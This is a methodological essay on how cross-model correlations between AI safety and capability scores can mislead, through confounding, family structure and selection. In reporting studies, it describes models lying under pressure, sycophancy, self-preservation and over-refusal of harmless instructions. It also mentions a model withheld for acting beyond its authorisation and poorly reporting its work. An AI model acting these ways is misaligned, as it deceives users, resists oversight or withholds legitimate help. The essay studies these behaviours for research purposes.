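The capability correlations are also correlations across models, so they have the usual problems. For example, eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen1.5. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a forum post about the study. In the comments, one of the authors agreed with a critic that the correlations do not establish any intrinsic or causal connection, and that they depend on the choice of models and capability tests. The author defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

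According to the same reply, the method makes most sense within one class of models, meaning those made with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. An earlier draft of the paper emphasized this more. The reasoning is that a technique such as reinforcement learning from human feedback can link capability to a safety property that was previously unrelated to it, so a panel that mixes classes averages over different relationships.

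Comparing the base and chat results allows a partial check, and the differences are smaller and less consistent than expected. Sycophancy has almost the same correlation with capability in both classes (−0.66 and −0.67). But when models write their own answers to TruthfulQA and a judge scores only whether they are true, the correlation with capability is 0.75 among base models and 0.33 among chat models. A chat model can score well on that measure by declining to comment, so the gap may arise because assistant training changes how models answer. Adjusting a chat model's score by a relationship estimated on base models would then remove far too much.

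### Honesty and scale

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates lying from being mistaken, which TruthfulQA can't do. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, such as when drafting a press statement. Other prompts ask about it neutrally several times, and if the answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief. The model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. Its accuracy is how often the belief is true, and its honesty score is the share of examples on which it does not lie.

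Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. If compute were the only link between accuracy and honesty, their correlation would be about the product of these figures, −0.52. The actual correlation is −0.55 across the 32 models in the published results. Controlling for compute leaves a partial correlation of about −0.07, though this is a rough figure because the two sets of models differ slightly. The negative correlation between accuracy and honesty is therefore about what we would expect if larger training runs increased both accuracy and lying.

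The scoring partly explains why lying increases with compute. A model can't lie about something on which it has no belief, and small models often have none. Llama-3.2-1B lied on 13% of examples, the lowest rate in the panel, so it ranks as the most honest model by this score. But it also had the lowest rate of honest answers, at 14%. If we correlate accuracy with the share of honest answers instead, the correlation changes from −0.55 to +0.10.

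Neither version is quite fair, because ignorance raises a model's score on the first and lowers it on the second. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also ran the analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief, and the negative correlation between compute and honesty weakened but did not vanish. They found no correlation on a stricter version that counts one lie in ten attempts as a failure. The safest reading is that scale did not make these models more honest, and may have made them somewhat less so. The newest models in the panel are from early 2025.

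### One factor behind 37 behaviours

A year later, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reported a broader test, in which models that scored higher on one measure tended to score higher on nearly all the others. It ran 24 models from nine developers through 904 scenarios, many of them conversations in which the user applies more pressure at each turn. In one, the user asks for help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites experience at a famous start-up programme when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' scores on a sample of 50.

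The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, from protecting privacy to accepting shutdown. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. The first principal component, which the paper calls a general alignment factor, explained 60.2% of the variation, and the second explained only 7.8%. These results alone would give a developer little reason to worry about tradeoffs between safety properties.

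Capability accounts for part of the pattern. Among the 19 models with a published score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability tests, the general factor correlated with that score at 0.72. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that capability explains 52% of the variance in the general factor, but with 19 models the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.40 to 0.88, so the share could be from 16% to 78%.

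We can roughly estimate the effect of adjusting for capability. A typical behaviour correlates with the factor at 0.74. If capability affects behaviours only through that factor, it correlates with a typical behaviour at about 0.74 × 0.72 = 0.53. The adjustment then lowers the average correlation between two behaviours from 0.54 to (0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.36, which is still positive.

The most obvious explanation for the remaining correlation is similar training. Petrova and Burden warn that the factor may reflect a single trait, or may appear because developers apply similar training to many safety goals at once. A company works on privacy, manipulation and sabotage together if it has a large safety team, and otherwise neglects all three. The factor would then measure effort, and would be weak evidence about whether training a model on one behaviour improves the others. Petrova and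 Burden suggest that such transfer may happen, but comparing finished models can't test it.

One behaviour, self-preservation, loads negatively on the factor, at −0.113. In Petrova and Burden's scoring guide, the top mark goes to a model that supports keeping its own off switch. Unless they reversed the scores before the analysis, the negative sign means that well-aligned models did slightly worse on this behaviour. Petrova and Burden instead read it as meaning that well-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. They see a possible tension here, because a useful agent has to persist with its goals while a controllable one has to accept interruption. The choice of reading hardly matters for the result, because with 24 models, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant, and the strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and another behaviour was only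 −0.26.

Most of the honesty behaviours in Petrova and Burden's panel load strongly on a factor that rises with capability, whereas MASK found that honesty fell as compute increased. The studies used different tests, and MASK included many models with fewer than ten billion parameters, while Petrova and Burden's later panel consists of much stronger models. An adjustment based on the relationship in one panel could therefore increase the error in the other.

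### Newer models are usually more capable models

Release date is a common cause that panels rarely record. A newer model has usually had more compute, better data and more recent safety training, and its developer has had longer to study the published benchmarks. Any two properties that improve over time will correlate across a panel of models that spans several years, even if developers worked on each one separately.

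Petrova and Burden's results include several pairs of older and newer models from the same company:

| Developer | Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 3.69 | GPT-5.2 | 4.53 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.33 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.66 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.66 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 4.00 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 3.70 |
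| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.45 | Llama 4 Maverick | 3.51 |

The newer model scores higher in every comparison, by amounts that range from trivial to large. Mistral Large 3 came last in the panel with 2.92 despite being recent, so a recent release date does not guarantee a high score.

In the MASK results, some of the more accurate models also lied more. Llama-2-70B lied on 27% of examples and had an accuracy of 41%, compared with 44% and 74% for Llama-3.1-70B and 45% and 76% for Llama-3.3-70B. All three have 70 billion parameters, so a researcher who measured capability by parameter count would treat them as equally capable.

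Capability, compute and release date are hard to adjust for all at once because they are correlated with one another. In MASK, the correlation between compute and accuracy is 0.87, so compute accounts for 76% of the variation in accuracy (0.87 squared). Adjusting for compute leaves only the other 24% for estimating how accuracy itself relates to lying, and some of that is measurement error. The data therefore can't show whether models lie more because they know more or because of something else that comes with a larger training run. A panel could separate these explanations if it included models that don't follow this pattern, such as recent small models and old large ones.

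### Changing only the size

Another approach is to hold the developer and the training method fixed and let size vary. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, took seven Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and gave each the same corrective training for one of three faults: false answers on TruthfulQA, sycophantic agreement with a persona's stated view, and risky stated dispositions such as a wish for power. The training adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones alone. Canale measured how much compute each model needed before the fault fell below a fixed target, and fitted

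compute needed = a × N^α,

where N is the number of parameters. If α is 1, the cost of correction grows in proportion to the model. If it is below 1, correction gets relatively cheaper as models grow.

| Fault | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | α (adjusted 95% interval) | Correction compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Falls from 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | × 0.9 |
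| Risky dispositions | Between 37% and 48%, little trend | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | × 3.0 |
| Sycophancy | Rises from 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | × 7.8 |

False answers and risky dispositions become relatively easier to correct, while the interval for sycophancy includes 1. The second column is more useful here because it shows how common each fault is, which the exponents don't measure. Truthfulness improves with size and resistance to sycophancy gets worse, so a plot of one against the other across these seven models would slope downwards, as it would if there were a tradeoff.

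Canale also measured how training against each fault affected the others. Training against sycophancy changed the rates of false answers and risky dispositions by at most about two percentage points on average, so the downward slope came from size, at least for this training method. Training on truthfulness cut risky dispositions by 16 points, and training on dispositions cut false answers by 14, although size had affected the two rates differently. The correlation across sizes would have misled us about both pairs. The transfer results come from one training run per size. The questions also had only two possible answers, so some of the shared improvement may come from practice with the format.

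Some of the exponents also depend on the choice of target. The largest models started with a false-answer rate of 12%, close to the 10% target, so they had little to correct. When Canale instead measured the compute needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent for false answers was 0.57, against 0.09 for the original target measured in a comparable way. The Qwen2.5 models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings as well as size.

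### When adjusting for capability misleads

Adjusting for capability removes only the effect of what the capability score measures. The twelve tests in *Safetywashing* consist of fairly short questions, and none requires a model to use tools or carry out a long task. Wang and colleagues' capability score has the same gap. Suppose that true capability, including skill as an agent, correlates +0.7 with one safety score and −0.6 with another, and that this alone produces a correlation of −0.42 between them. If the available capability score correlates 0.8 with true capability, its correlations with the safety scores are only +0.56 and −0.48, and adjusting for it leaves a partial correlation of −0.21. Half of the spurious correlation remains, and it looks more convincing because it has been adjusted for capability.

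Adjustment can also remove a real tradeoff. Suppose developers filter biology out of their training data to different degrees. Heavier filtering makes a model safer, the model knows less biology as a result, and so it is less use to doctors:

safety → knowledge → usefulness

Suppose a developer makes models safer by filtering out knowledge, which also makes them less useful. If safety correlates −0.7 with knowledge, knowledge correlates +0.8 with usefulness, and filtering affects usefulness only through knowledge, then safety and usefulness correlate at −0.56. Adjusting for knowledge reduces that correlation to exactly zero, even though the tradeoff is real. Researchers call capability lost to safety training an alignment tax, and adjusting for capability removes that tax from the estimate. The mistake can't be detected from the correlations alone, because a common cause could produce the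 same three values.

In language models, causation probably runs both ways, since more compute changes how a model behaves and safety training changes what it can do. Whether safety training lowers or raises capability may even depend on the model's size. Canale's review of earlier work cites a finding that training on human feedback made models below about ten billion parameters somewhat less capable but improved larger models' performance on certain tests.

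A third mistake is to adjust for something that both properties affect. For example, an analyst might use user ratings to measure capability, because they are easy to find and correlate with it. Suppose that users like models that are honest and models that are quick to help, that each property correlates +0.6 with the rating, and that the two properties are uncorrelated. After adjustment for the rating, their correlation is (0 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = −0.56. Among models with the same rating, the less honest ones tend to be quicker to help, because otherwise their ratings would be lower, so the adjustment creates a negative correlation that looks like a tradeoff.

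What to adjust for therefore depends on a causal diagram, which the correlations don't reveal. Canale recommends reporting trends before and after adjusting for a capability score. If the two agree, the diagram matters less. If a tension appears in only one, the reader needs to know which variables affect which, and the most direct way to find out is to change something in a single model.

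## Model families and Simpson's paradox

Models in the same family share much more than a level of capability, and researchers can't measure everything they share. But researchers can still compare models only within the same family, which can greatly change a correlation or even reverse its sign.

### Between families and within them

Here are two invented panels, each with three families of three models. Each pair of numbers gives one model's scores on two properties:

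| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | (58, 62), (60, 60), (62, 58) | (58, 78), (60, 80), (62, 82) |
| Family B | (68, 72), (70, 70), (72, 68) | (68, 68), (70, 70), (72, 72) |
| Family C | (78, 82), (80, 80), (82, 78) | (78, 58), (80, 60), (82, 62) |
| Correlation within each family | −1 | +1 |
| Correlation across all nine models | +0.92 | −0.92 |

In the first panel, a model that does better than others in its family on one property always does worse on the other. The correlation across all nine models is still positive because family C does better than family A on both properties. In the second panel, the correlation across all models suggests a tradeoff that doesn't appear within any family.

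This is Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces similar observations to 1899.

The reversal is a matter of arithmetic. A model's distance from the overall average is its distance from its family's average plus the family's distance from the overall average. If we multiply these distances for the two scores and average over all the models, the mixed terms cancel, because distances from a family's own average add up to zero within that family. This leaves

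total covariance = between-family covariance + within-family covariance.

In the first panel, the family averages are 10 points below, equal to and 10 points above the overall average on both scores, so the between-family covariance is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 66.7. The within-family covariance is (−4 + 0 − 4) / 3 = −2.7, so the total covariance is 64. Each score has a variance of 66.7 + 2.7 = 69.3, so the correlation is 64 / 69.3 = 0.92.

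The same split works for correlations. Let B be the share of a score's variance that lies between families. Then

r = r_between × √(B_x × B_y) + r_within × √((1 − B_x)(1 − B_y)).

Here B is 0.96 for both scores, so r = 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. When families differ this much, the correlations within them barely affect the pooled correlation.

Real language models have produced such reversals. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether the similarity between a model's internal representations of two African languages predicts how well the model transfers a skill from one to the other. The correlation was −0.18 across all 396 combinations of language pair and model, but +0.37 to +0.60 within each of the three models. The model with the highest average similarity happened to perform worst. The groups here were single models, and the data points were language pairs.

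*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) compared trained models that differed in the amount of training data, the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and the number of layers. The overall trend between translation quality and some other measures of the models was the opposite of the trends within groups. A few models with very high learning rates translated badly and shifted the overall trend line towards them. The researchers could identify the cause because they had chosen the settings themselves, which is rarely possible with commercial models.

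### Seventy-two models and a hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found almost no correlation across all 72 models they tested, but strong negative correlations within two model families. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot. It received a description of a patient's room, a list of 11 things the robot could do, and one instruction.

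The 270 harmful instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving a patient someone else's medication. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one as a harmless instruction with similar wording and judged the responses. The violation rate is the share of harmful instructions for which the tested model's response broke at least one principle of the American Medical Association's ethics code. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless instructions that the tested model explicitly refused. Both are failure rates, so a negative correlation between them may indicate a tradeoff.

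The average violation rate was 54.4%, with a range from 6.3% to 98.1%, and the average over-refusal rate was 11.9%. Across all the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated. But Nakao and Takemoto noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused 33.5% and 25.9% of the harmless instructions, more than other Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro refused 46.3% and 34.4%, far more than later Gemini models. This led them to calculate the correlation within each of these two families:

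| Models | Number | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | −0.10 | −0.32 to +0.14 |
| Claude | 7 | −0.89 | −0.98 to −0.43 |
| Gemini | 7 | −0.82 | −0.97 to −0.18 |

The intervals come from Fisher's formula and treat every model as independent. Nakao and Takemoto conclude that safety trades off against usefulness within model families but not across the whole panel.

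That conclusion rests on 14 of the 72 models. They report no such correlation for the 12 GPT models or the 17 Llama models, although larger families would give more precise estimates.

The published family averages, which run from 13.5% for Claude to 80.7% for Llama, imply that roughly 60% of the variation in violation rates lies between families. If half the variation in over-refusal does too, and every family has a tradeoff with a correlation of −0.85, the between-family correlation would have to be about +0.5 to produce the pooled correlation of −0.10. Families that carry out fewer harmful instructions would also have to tend to refuse fewer harmless ones, which could happen if some companies' models are better at recognising harm. But the pooled correlation would be just as easy to explain if the other families had no tradeoff.

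The p-values also need adjustment. Nakao and Takemoto report 0.007 for Claude and 0.023 for Gemini, which match the usual approximation. If no two models tied, counting all 5,040 orderings of seven models gives 0.012 and 0.034 instead. A Bonferroni correction for the six named families lowers the threshold to 0.0083, and neither recomputed p-value is below it.

Together, though, the two results are more convincing than either alone. If the two rates were unrelated in every family, there would be only about a 0.4% chance of at least two of the six families showing negative correlations this unlikely. That figure is too low, because it assumes that successive releases from one company are independent. It also accounts for the choice of two families out of six, but not for the choice to split by family. Nakao and Takemoto tested the pattern on the same scores in which they had found it, so a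 fair test would need new Claude and Gemini models.

Even if the pattern is real, we can't infer its cause from it. Two releases of Claude can differ in size, training data and capability as well as in how strictly they refuse. Claude's violation rate fell with each generation while the latest models over-refused more, so anything that changed over time could be responsible. In the Gemini family, however, the older models over-refused the most, so a single industry-wide trend can't easily explain both families.

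Each family may have its own explanation. The Gemini group seems to include a model specialised for robots. Nakao and Takemoto also disabled extended reasoning in every model except the Gemini Pro models, where users can't switch it off. Some of the differences between Gemini models may therefore come from whether they reasoned before answering rather than how strictly Google trained them.

Nakao and Takemoto also took the 17 models with violation rates above 80% and added reminders to behave responsibly to their instructions. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, while over-refusal rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. In one extreme case, the over-refusal rate of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. None of the 17 was a Claude or Gemini model, so the experiment can't confirm the tradeoff in those families.

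### When to split the data

It may seem obvious that the within-family figures are the ones to trust, since they compare like with like. Pearl uses an invented drug trial to show that this isn't always so. The table gives the number of patients who recovered:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

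The drug looks helpful overall but harmful to both men and women. Men were more likely to take it and more likely to recover with or without it. Sex is a confounder, so the separate figures for men and women are the right ones, and the drug is harmful.

Suppose instead that the numbers are the same, but the two groups are patients with low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, splitting the data this way hides part of its benefit, just as adjusting for knowledge hid the tradeoff caused by filtering biology out of training data. In that case the pooled figures are right, and the drug helps.

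Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for choosing between pooled and split data, based on a causal diagram. To estimate the effect of X on Y, we should split the data by a third variable if X does not affect that variable and splitting blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Such paths create a correlation that does not come from X causing Y. In some diagrams, the third variable blocks only some of these paths, and neither the pooled nor the split data give the right answer.

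For refusals, X might be how strictly a company trains a model to refuse, and Y how often the model refuses harmless requests. One possible diagram is

strictness ← family → over-refusal.

Here a family's data and expertise affect over-refusal directly, and the family also affects how strict the training is. Family is then a confounder, and we should compare models within families. Another possibility is

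family → strictness → over-refusal.

In this diagram, companies differ only in how strict they choose to be. Family is a label for the choice we want to study, so there is no back-door path. Comparing only models within a family would discard the differences in strictness between companies, which are the most informative ones.

Some evidence suggests that family labels reflect companies' choices. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, gave twelve models from four companies over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. On the requests that divided the models most, Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others, usually with an explanation and an alternative. OpenAI's o3 refused without explanation more often than any other model.

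Claude models gave more weight than others to ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's models to efficiency, but preferences about social equity and business effectiveness showed no clear pattern by company. Models from the same company also differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests that later Claude models mostly answered. Zhang and colleagues add that pretraining data and training methods may contribute to all these differences. Model family therefore probably reflects companies' choices and is also a confounder, so neither the pooled nor the within-family correlation is quite right.

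The choice also depends on who is using the data. A hospital choosing among the 72 models can use the pooled result, which shows that a low violation rate doesn't usually come with a high over-refusal rate. A company planning its next model would learn more from the differences among its own releases, though it would still have to separate the effect of strictness from the effects of other changes.

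### Three ways to allow for family

The simplest method is fixed effects. We subtract each family's average from its models' scores and correlate what is left, which gives the within-family correlation from the formula above. This removes the influence of anything that is the same throughout a family, even if nobody has measured it. Things that vary within a family, such as release date, can still affect the correlation, and a family with only one model contributes nothing to it.

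Fixed effects also assume that the relationship is the same in every family. If it were strongly negative for Claude and positive for Llama, the estimate would be an average that describes neither. A reader of Wang and colleagues' results, which come from small groups of models, might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the relationship differs between families just because the separate estimates do.

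Linguists have disagreed over this problem. A 2011 study tested each language family separately to see whether certain features of languages evolve together, and concluded that the answer varied widely between families. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) directly compared a model with one pattern for all families against a model with a separate pattern for each, and the shared pattern fitted the data better. The equivalent for AI models would be to test whether a single correlation fits all the families before interpreting differences between them.

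Mixed models are a compromise between pooling the data and splitting them. They predict one score from another like this:

y = a + b × x + family adjustment + error.

A random-effects model treats each family's adjustment as a draw from a normal distribution and estimates the variance of that distribution. If the variance is large, the results are close to those from fixed effects, which estimate each adjustment freely. If the variance is zero, the model makes no adjustment and gives the same slope as an ordinary regression on the pooled data.

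Nakao and Takemoto used a mixed model to predict violation rates from size and release date for 45 open-weight models. The predicted violation rate fell by about 10.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) and by about 13 points for each standard deviation later in release date. The estimated variance between families was zero, so the analysis effectively ignored family. They take this to mean that size and release date explain most of the differences between the open-weight families, but they warn that the panel had only four such families, which is too few to estimate a variance well. The analysis also left out Claude, Gemini and any measure of over-refusal, so it is not evidence for or against the tradeoff they found.

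A standard mixed model assumes that the family adjustments are unrelated to x. This assumption fails if, for example, the companies with the strictest models are also the best at recognising harmless requests. The estimated slope then blends the between-family and within-family slopes. We can avoid this by entering the family's average x and each model's difference from that average as separate predictors. In the first invented panel, the slope would be +1 between families and −1 within them.

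Family adjustments also account only crudely for how models are related. *Computational Typology* points out that they ignore the structure inside families and assume that relatives are equally alike in every family. In the hospital study, several medical models were built on Llama 3, so they are probably more similar to one another than to Llama 3.2. GPT models, which range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, also varied more than Claude models, with standard deviations in violation rate of 21.1 and 5.9 points respectively.

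### Family trees

In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) argued that many studies comparing species were statistically invalid because they treated related species as independent data points. Biologists have a method that accounts for this relatedness by using the whole family tree.

Felsenstein proposed using the differences between related species, called independent contrasts. When two species split from a common ancestor, the difference between them depends only on what has happened since, so it is independent of the difference between another pair elsewhere on the tree. We first compare the closest relatives, then estimate each pair's ancestor by averaging and compare the ancestors in the same way. For n species, this gives n − 1 independent contrasts.

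The contrasts need scaling because species that separated long ago have had more time to diverge. Felsenstein assumes that traits change by Brownian motion, in small random steps with no preferred direction. The variance of the difference between two species then grows in proportion to the length of the branches between them. Dividing each contrast by its standard deviation puts all the contrasts on the same scale.

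Suppose that four AI models form two pairs of relatives, with scores of (58, 62) and (62, 58) in one pair and (78, 82) and (82, 78) in the other. Their ordinary correlation is +0.92. The two contrasts within pairs are (4, −4) and (4, −4), and the contrast between the pairs' averages is (20, 20). If the branch from each model back to its pair's ancestor has length 1 and each earlier branch has length L, the variances are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 + 2L. The correlation of the scaled contrasts is then

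r = (400 / (1 + 2L) − 16) / (400 / (1 + 2L) + 16).

This is +0.47 for L = 4, zero for L = 12, and −0.53 for L = 40. The longer the two families have developed separately, the less surprising the large gap between them is, so it gets less weight.

For AI models, nobody knows the right value of L. Companies rarely publish which model they built from which, and the months between releases don't reliably indicate how much a model's behaviour changed. Developers also alter refusals deliberately, whereas Brownian motion consists of random steps. Some developers train on the outputs of other companies' models, so traits can pass between branches, which a family tree can't show.

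Felsenstein notes that the problem disappears when a trait adapts to current conditions so fast that ancestry has no influence. If each round of post-training completely reset a model's refusals, a shared base model would not make two models more alike. But companies would still tend to reuse their post-training methods, and Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour varies less within families than between them.

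Researchers who don't know the whole tree can limit the comparison to pairs that are clearly related, though Felsenstein notes that this discards at least half the data. The hospital study contains 14 such pairs, each with a medical model and its general-purpose counterpart. Nakao and Takemoto report that the medical model had the lower violation rate in only seven of them. They also measured over-refusal in all these models, so they could check whether the medical model tended to have more of it in those seven pairs. However, several of the medical models started from versions of Llama 3, and pairs that share a starting model would not be independent.

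### One model per family

Another option is to keep one model from each family. Linguists long used a version of this called balanced sampling. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) argues that this method ignores most of the available data and still doesn't make the remaining languages fully independent.

A single AI model may also not represent its family well, because training is partly random. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 25 pretraining data recipes, with three base models per recipe that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They gave each base model the same safety training twice with different seeds, producing 150 models of about a billion parameters each.

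They then measured how often each model failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The variation between models broke down as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Seed in post-training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half the variation came from differences between models that shared a recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. Estimating a recipe's average rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three base models per recipe reduced the error to 1.99 points.

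Commercial families probably differ from one another more than these recipes do, because companies also use different safety training. The models here were also very small, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. Still, a difference of a few points between two companies' flagship models, or between two releases from one company, could be partly luck.

### Panels with only two developers

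None of these methods helps much when a panel contains only two families. Felsenstein calls this "a worst case of sorts" and illustrates it with 40 simulated species in two groups of 20. Neither group shows a significant relationship between the two traits, but the groups have different averages, and an ordinary regression on all 40 species is significant at the 0.05 level. The 40 species amount to about three independent data points. Two averages always lie on a straight line, so comparing the groups can't provide evidence of a general relationship.

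In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models. Two of the tests used factual questions and did not let the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time and rarely gave false answers on the test about real people. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. A plot of the six models would suggest a tradeoff between answering questions and avoiding false statements.

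But the main contrast is between two companies, so it amounts to one comparison. If two companies' models differ clearly on ten properties and each company is ahead on five, 25 of the 45 pairs of properties will correlate negatively across a panel of their models, whether or not any of the properties affect one another.

The two companies' models also differed in ways that could affect both refusals and false answers. OpenAI suggests that the models may have struggled because their developers optimised them assuming they could search the web. That assumption may have been stronger for some models than others. The questions in one test were chosen because ChatGPT found them difficult. OpenAI warns that the comparison is not exact and does not support sweeping claims.

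On the harder test, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. We can't tell from this ratio alone whether the Claude models were closer to refusing questions at random or to recognising which ones they would get wrong. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it refused 70 at random, it would be left with about 15 right and 15 wrong, having given up as many correct answers as false ones. A model that knew only 20 of the answers could also end up with 15 right and 15 wrong, by refusing mostly the questions it would have got wrong.

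OpenAI's own models don't show a simple tradeoff either. On the test about real people, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did better than o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-4o had the best result of all six models. Four models from one company are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that developers could already do better than the contrast between o3 and Claude would suggest.

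## How the choice of models can create or hide a correlation

Splitting a panel by family doesn't account for how the models in it were chosen. Developers decided which models to release, and researchers decided which of those to test. Either decision can create a correlation between two properties that are unrelated across all the models developers have built, or hide a correlation that exists. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

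### Releasing models that are good enough overall

Suppose a developer's models vary independently on two properties, X and Y, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer releases a model only if its total, X + Y, is above average. Among the released models, X and Y have a correlation of −0.47. If the developer releases only the top tenth, the correlation is −0.71.

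This is Berkson's paradox, which Joseph Berkson described in hospital patients in 1946. A hospital patient who doesn't have one disease must be there for some other reason, so two unrelated diseases can look as if they protect against each other. In the same way, a released model that is poor on X is probably good on Y, or the developer would have held it back.

To derive the figures, let S = X + Y and D = X − Y. These are independent, and each has a variance of 2. Selecting models by their total therefore leaves the variance of D at 2, but shrinks the variance of S to 2k, where k is the fraction that remains. Since X = (S + D)/2 and Y = (S − D)/2, the covariance of X and Y is (Var(S) − Var(D))/4, and each has a variance of (Var(S) + Var(D))/4. Dividing one by the other gives

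r = (k − 1) / (k + 1).

For the upper half of a normal distribution, k = 1 − 2/π = 0.363, so r = −0.47. For the top tenth, k = 0.169 and r = −0.71. The correlation approaches −1 as the cutoff rises.

Selection can also erase or reverse a positive correlation. If X and Y have a correlation of +0.5 across all the developer's models, it drops to +0.04 among models with above-average totals and to −0.33 among the tenth with the highest totals.

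The type of rule matters as well as its strictness. These are the results for two independent properties:

| Release rule | Models released | Correlation among them |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100% | 0 |
| Hold back models that are below average on both properties | 75% | −0.30 |
| Require an above-average total | 50% | −0.47 |
| Require a total in the top tenth | 10% | −0.71 |
| Require an above-average score on each property | 25% | 0 |

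Requiring a separate minimum score for each property creates no correlation, because passing one test does not help predict the score on the other. The negative correlation appears when strength in one property can make up for weakness in the other. Leaderboards probably select models this way too, since people rarely list models that aren't good at anything.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in how it told users about its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (*OpenAI delays latest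 model over security concerns*, 2026).

Leaving the model out could affect different correlations in opposite ways. It was apparently weak at both staying within scope and reporting its work, so its absence lowers the correlation between those two properties. But it was also persistent, as we would expect if persistence trades off against staying within scope, so its absence makes that tradeoff harder to see.

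We can't tell from one case how large these effects are. We would need to know how many versions developers hold back and how those versions scored. We also don't know whether OpenAI let strengths offset weaknesses or set a separate minimum for each property.

### Plotting only the best models

A more extreme filter keeps only the models on the panel's Pareto frontier. The frontier slopes downward by construction, so without ties the rank correlation among these models is exactly −1. In the invented table of six models, dropping C and D changes the correlation from −0.83 to −1.

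A significance test doesn't detect this. With five frontier models, the p-value is 0.017, even though the result was certain before anyone scored a model. Judging how the two properties are related also requires the models that the plot leaves out.

### A negative correlation that earlier studies missed

Choosing too narrow a range of models can also hide a tradeoff. Machine learning researchers often compare a model's accuracy on data from the same source as its training data with its accuracy on data from other sources. Several studies had found that the two usually rise together, and a large study in 2022 reported no tradeoff on any of its datasets. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such studies had missed negative correlations because they sampled too narrow a set of models.

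Suppose one kind of object usually appears against one background in the training images and against a different background elsewhere. Models that rely more on the background will do better on images like the training ones and worse on images where the background has changed, so accuracy on the two kinds of images will be negatively correlated across models.

Teney and colleagues' main experiment tested models on detecting tumours in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They started with ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten different seeds and between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models.

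They then repeated the process with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalises them for relying on the same features. This added 24,000 models with a much wider range of accuracies.

Among the 1,000 standard models, the retraining seed made little difference, but varying the number of epochs produced a negative correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy within nearly all of the ten networks. This pattern was sometimes hard to see because familiar accuracy varied by only a point or two. It was obvious among the 24,000 more diverse models, where the two accuracies rose together until shifted accuracy peaked and began to fall.

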